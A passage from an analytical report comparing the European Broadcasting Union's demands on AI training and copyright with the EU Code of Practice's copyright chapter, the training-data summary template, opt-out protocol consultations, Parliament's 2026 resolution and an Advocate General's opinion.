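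The point about transaction costs is good, but it applies least to the EBU's members, because they are few, many are large, and a developer could negotiate with them as it does with big publishers. The claim that training does no harm is also hard to apply to news. A chatbot can take a broadcaster's audience by summarising its reports without reproducing their wording. The EBU had warned of this in 2023. Data would be needed to show whether such summaries reduce broadcasters' audiences, and Bruegel's short article offers none.

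Bruegel and the rightsholders did agree that developers could avoid the opt-out rule by obtaining data from third parties or by means other than crawling.

### The News Integrity principles

On 5 May 2025, five weeks after the deadline for comments on the third draft, the EBU and the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) launched an initiative called News Integrity in the Age of AI. They presented it at a news media congress in Kraków. The North American and Asia-Pacific broadcasting unions endorsed it, along with a Latin American alliance of television stations and the magazine association FIPP. The EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) sets out five principles:

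1. AI models and tools may use news content only if the originator has authorised it.
2. When others benefit from current, reliable news, its value must be "fairly recognized".
3. Citizens must be able to see the original source behind AI-generated material.
4. AI tools will benefit from drawing on a plurality of news media.
5. Technology companies should enter a formal dialogue with news organisations to develop standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

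The first principle reverses the opt-out logic of Article 4 by requiring developers to get permission first, so a broadcaster that does nothing has not agreed. It also covers "tools", so it would apply to a chatbot that looks up current headlines as well as to a model trained on old ones. In 2021 the EBU had only asked what the exception allowed, but it now wanted developers to need permission, at least for news. The principles do not cover drama, documentaries or music.

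The EBU was vaguer about money, and the principle doesn't specify a price or method of payment. "Fairly recognized" can mean a licence fee, but a company could claim that linking to the source recognises the value of news. The loose wording may have helped to unite public broadcasters with commercial publishers, whose finances differ greatly. But if a broadcaster can refuse permission under the first principle, it can also charge for granting it.

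The EBU described the principles as the basis for "a joint code of practice", which had no formal connection to the EU Code. The EU Code is based on the AI Act, whereas the joint code was a proposed agreement between technology companies and news media around the world, without a regulator's backing. A developer could have signed the EU Code and rejected the first News Integrity principle without contradicting itself, because the Code would still let it train on lawfully accessible news for which nobody had reserved the rights.

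## The final Code and template, and how they meet the EBU's demands

The final copyright chapter of 10 July 2025 is stricter than the third draft in several places. The experts dropped "best efforts" from the opt-out rule and required signatories to publish details of their crawlers. But they deleted the commitment on datasets compiled by others. As in the AI Office's early outline, the template requires developers to name only the top 10% of the domains they scraped.

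### The five copyright measures

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory sets out its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date and makes someone responsible for carrying it out. Publishing a summary of the policy remains optional.

Measure 1.2 keeps the third draft's two rules on lawful access, which concern paywalls and officially recognised pirate sites. Signatories now commit to exclude the pirate sites from crawling, where the draft asked only for reasonable efforts to do so. An EU website will link to the official lists of these sites.

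Measure 1.3, on opt-outs, matters most to broadcasters. It keeps the robots.txt rule and adds a firm commitment to "identify and comply with" other machine-readable protocols. The third draft's limits on those protocols largely remain. A protocol that is not a formal standard must be widely adopted and "generally agreed" in talks at EU level. The Commission did not start consulting on such protocols until December 2025, so at first the firmer commitment covered little beyond robots.txt.

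The same measure requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and to notify rightsholders automatically of changes, for example through a web feed. A broadcaster that blocks crawlers by name can therefore learn of new crawlers without writing to every company.

The final text is weaker on third-party data. It replaces the third draft's check on whether a dataset's compiler had followed robots.txt with only a note that copyright law still applies to such data. A developer that takes the documentary clip from an existing dataset breaks no opt-out commitment in the Code, even if the compiler ignored every reservation, so the broadcaster would have to go to court. The commitments do cover a contractor that crawls the web on the developer's behalf.

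Measure 1.4, on model outputs, requires signatories to take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation replaces the prohibition. The measure would help a broadcaster if a chatbot reproduced one of its scripts word for word, but probably not if the chatbot summarised one of its bulletins in new words, which is closer to what the EBU feared in 2023.

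Measure 1.5 requires signatories to provide a contact point and a complaints procedure. They must act on complaints "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. The final Code thus adds a time limit that the third draft lacked, but "reasonable" leaves room for delay. Complaints must still concern a breach of the Code.

### The template's fields

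The template has three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. The European Commission requires the following:

| Subject | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Size and type of data | One of three size bands for each medium; for video, under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or over 1 million |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning over 3% of the public data in its medium; a general description of the rest |
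| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and which media they cover |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; collection period; types of website; the top 10% of domains |
| User data, AI-generated data and other sources | Mostly general descriptions, plus the names of AI models that generated training data, if they are on the market |
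| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and to remove illegal content |

The size bands are so wide that a developer who trained a model on 500,000 hours of video would tick the same box even after adding or removing a broadcaster's entire archive of 50,000 hours.

Providers must cover every stage of training in the summary. If they train a model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. They do not have to report material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless they also use it to train the model. The EBU's News Integrity principles, however, expressly cover news that chatbots look up in this way.

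### When a broadcaster's domain appears

Suppose a large developer scrapes 2 million domains and uses content from all of them. It ranks the domains by how much content it took and publishes the top 10%, or 200,000 names. The list includes a national broadcaster ranked 30,000th but not a regional station ranked 250,000th, whose staff cannot tell from the summary whether the developer scraped their site.

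A small or medium-sized developer has to list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. With the same 2 million domains, 5% would be 100,000, so the developer would have to list only 1,000, and the national broadcaster would be left off too.

The 10% is counted in domains, not data. Because websites vary widely in size, the top tenth may well account for most of the scraped material. The rule is therefore more useful to large broadcasters than the figure suggests, and less useful to small ones. The ranking must also be "representative" across text, images, audio and video, but the Commission gives no formula. If a developer counted bytes, a site full of video would rank far above a radio station's news pages.

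Even a large broadcaster could be missing from the summary. If the developer took the broadcaster's pages from a snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, they count as part of a public dataset, and the summary lists Common Crawl instead. The broadcaster could follow the link and search the archive, but the developer may have used only part of it and only has to describe in general terms how it selected the data. The documentary clip on a video platform would count towards the platform's domain.

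Suppose the national broadcaster finds its domain on the list. Its website has 40,000 news videos as well as articles and podcasts, but the entry is only a domain name, such as "example.com". The broadcaster cannot tell whether the developer copied all the videos, 400 of them, or only the articles. It also cannot tell whether it owns the rights in the copied material.

The lack of dates may be a bigger problem. If the broadcaster blocked the crawler in March 2025 and the summary gives a collection period from January 2024 to June 2025, the developer may have copied the site before the block, after it, or both. Under Article 4, whether the copying was lawful could depend on when it happened.

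The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from domains that are not on the list.

### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission argues that identifying individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires. It also wants to protect trade secrets, including how developers select and combine their data, so the level of detail required varies by source. Providers can disclose little about licensing deals because the rightsholders involved already know about them. They must say more about public datasets, which are not secret. The lower limits for small companies are meant to reduce their workload.

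The word "summary" is a good reason not to list every programme, but a weaker reason to leave out 90% of domains, because the developer has to rank them all anyway and can publish the list as a downloadable file. Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to leave out domains, since competitors would learn more from a full list about where a developer finds its data. But the Commission does not explain why 10% is the right balance.

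### The EBU's demands and the final texts

The EBU linked to the final Code and template on the page for its Intellectual Property Group's meeting of 17 September 2025. Its policy staff gave a presentation at the meeting, but only members can open it. The EBU does not appear to have published a verdict on either text.

The same is true of EBU replies to the Commission's consultation on opt-out protocols and to its call for evidence on copyright. The call ran from 13 May to 25 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. Other groups, such as News Media Europe, published their replies (*Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright*, 2026). It is unclear whether the EBU answered a further consultation, which closed on 3 November and covered AI and the piracy of live events, among other subjects (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright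 dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

In January 2026, the EBU commented on AI more generally, asking the Commission to assess the growing risks AI poses to media freedom and pluralism (EBU, 2026). In April, it published its priorities for new audiovisual rules, including the prominence of trusted content and protection against gatekeepers (EBU, 2026).

The assessments in this table are therefore an outside comparison and not the EBU's own view.

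| What the EBU wanted | What the final texts provide | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity on which opt-outs are valid, and methods that are practical for both sides (2021) | A firm commitment to robots.txt, and to other protocols once adopted or agreed | Partly met |
| Opt-outs possibly combined with licensing or contracts (2021) | No such system; licensing remains a private matter | Not met |
| Clarity on whether the exception covers AI training (2021) | The Code leaves this to the courts | Not met |
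| No central opt-out register (2021) | No register | Met, but the EU is now considering one |
| A way for media to find out whether developers used their content (2023) | The largest scraped domains, and voluntary answers about the rest | Partly met |
| Permission before AI companies use news (2025) | Developers may use lawfully accessible news unless the rightsholder has opted out | Not met |

The Code only partly settles the question of opt-outs. It specifies which ones signatories promise to obey, but expressly leaves rightsholders free to reserve their rights in any other appropriate manner. A court might therefore accept a sentence in a broadcaster's terms of use as a valid opt-out, even though a signatory's crawler could ignore it without breaching the Code.

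The EBU had hoped the summary would become "an actionable and practical tool". The summary's most practical part may be the field on opt-outs, where providers must describe the protocols they honoured. If a provider lists only robots.txt, a broadcaster that put its reservation in its videos' metadata has reason to think the provider never checked there.

### The rejection by other rightsholders

On 30 July 2025, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers, producers and other rightsholders rejected the Code, the template and the Commission's accompanying guidelines. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) calls the package "a missed opportunity" and a "betrayal" of the AI Act's objectives. The coalition asked the Commission to revisit the package and urged the Parliament and member states to challenge the process. Neither the EBU nor ACT signed, though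 some signatories have broadcasting companies as members.

The coalition complained that the Commission had "largely ignored" its feedback. This complaint is too sweeping for the Code, since the experts strengthened the opt-out rule and the duty to publish crawler information after the third draft. It fits the template better, because rightsholders had asked for complete lists and did not get them.

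One signatory, the news publishers' group News Media Europe, more specifically wanted providers to disclose every scraped domain and wanted a binding right to information on request, with deadlines and penalties. Both would have helped the regional station in 250,000th place. But the group was wrong to say that companies can avoid disclosure entirely by invoking trade secrets. The Commission took trade secrets into account when it decided what each field requires, and the template contains no general exemption for them.

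In its *AI Principles for Audiovisual Media Services* of June 2026, ACT, which represents commercial broadcasters, asks for URLs, information on whether access was restricted, and details of which opt-out signals developers recognised. It accepts that access could be "tiered". If rightsholders saw details that the public did not, broadcasters could check individual pages while developers' competitors learned less. This looks like a better answer to the trade-secret problem than a public list cut off at 10%, though someone would have to decide who gets access.

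### The missing list of opt-out protocols

The Commission consulted on additional opt-out protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review it at least every two years. Signatories would then have to comply with the listed protocols.

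The consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*. The Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and later published a summary, which CEPIC's *European Commission publishes summary report following TDM opt out protocol workshop* announced. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a September blog post by the technology industry association CCIA, reports that participants disagreed at the workshop too and that the Commission postponed the second one. No list appears to have followed.

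CCIA objects most strongly to two protocols that it says the Commission favours. One is TDMRep, which French publishers developed for reservations on websites. The other comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group and attaches the reservation to the media file. CCIA says that people can alter metadata in files, that platforms routinely strip it out, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. It would prefer to leave the matter to international standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains robots.txt.

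CCIA is right that metadata can be stripped from files, as might happen to the documentary clip. That is a reason for platforms to preserve metadata, but it does not justify ignoring a reservation that is still in the file. CCIA also warns the Commission against imposing standards unilaterally, and the Code's wording supports this warning because it requires a protocol without a formal standard to be "generally agreed". As long as AI companies withhold their agreement, they can argue that they have to obey only robots.txt and formally adopted standards.

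### Parliament's opt-out register

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), that went much further than the Code and template. Members welcomed the direction of the copyright chapter but noted "remaining shortcomings", and urged signatories to publish their policies and set time limits for complaints. They called for an itemised list of every protected work used for training. They also wanted courts to presume that a developer who was not fully transparent had used a protected work, unless the developer proved otherwise.

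That presumption could matter more to broadcasters than a longer list, because the developer would have to produce the evidence. The European Parliament also suggested exploring whether the related rights of news broadcasters could extend to uses beyond training, such as chatbots that look up current reports.

The resolution proposed that the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) manage a list of opt-outs. The list resembles the central register that the EBU opposed in 2021 because of its cost and administrative burden. Members of Parliament tried to limit those problems by saying that taking part should be simple and cheap, that the EUIPO could refer to existing catalogues, and that earlier opt-outs would remain valid. A broadcaster that never registered would therefore still be protected by its robots.txt file.

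The work could still be considerable. A broadcaster that publishes 200 videos a day would have to add 73,000 entries a year, after first checking which rights it controls in each video. If it fell behind, developers might treat the missing videos as available, regardless of the law.

The Commission was already studying a register based on digital fingerprints. Software would calculate a fingerprint from a video's content, so that a developer could recognise the video wherever it appeared. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an EU study concluded that such technology could help creators opt out effectively even when people share, reformat or rename their content. A fingerprint register would cover the clip on the video platform and weaken the EBU's case against registers, at least if broadcasters could create fingerprints automatically when they publish. It is not publicly known whether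 the EBU has changed its mind since 2021.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the register as only a "complementary" way to opt out. It also mentions the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty, which bars countries from making protection depend on registration. Parliament's records date the reply to 27 July 2026, but the Commission evidently wrote it before June, because the text refers to early June as still to come.

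In its reply, the European Commission defended the template and promised to monitor how it works and revise it if necessary. It also said it would "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get information. It did not promise a fuller list of domains or take up the proposed presumption.

### The Advocate General's opinion

The EBU's oldest question, whether the exception covers AI training, may stay open even after the Court of Justice rules in *Like Company v Google Ireland*. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. He nevertheless discussed them and argued that training involves acts of reproduction. He also saw no conflict with the normal exploitation of works and no unreasonable harm to rightsholders, which suggests that he would apply the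 exception to training, though the judges do not have to follow him.

Szpunar called the questions hypothetical partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles. A training summary that named the publisher's domain might have provided it. A publisher or broadcaster whose website falls outside the top 10% would have to find such evidence elsewhere.
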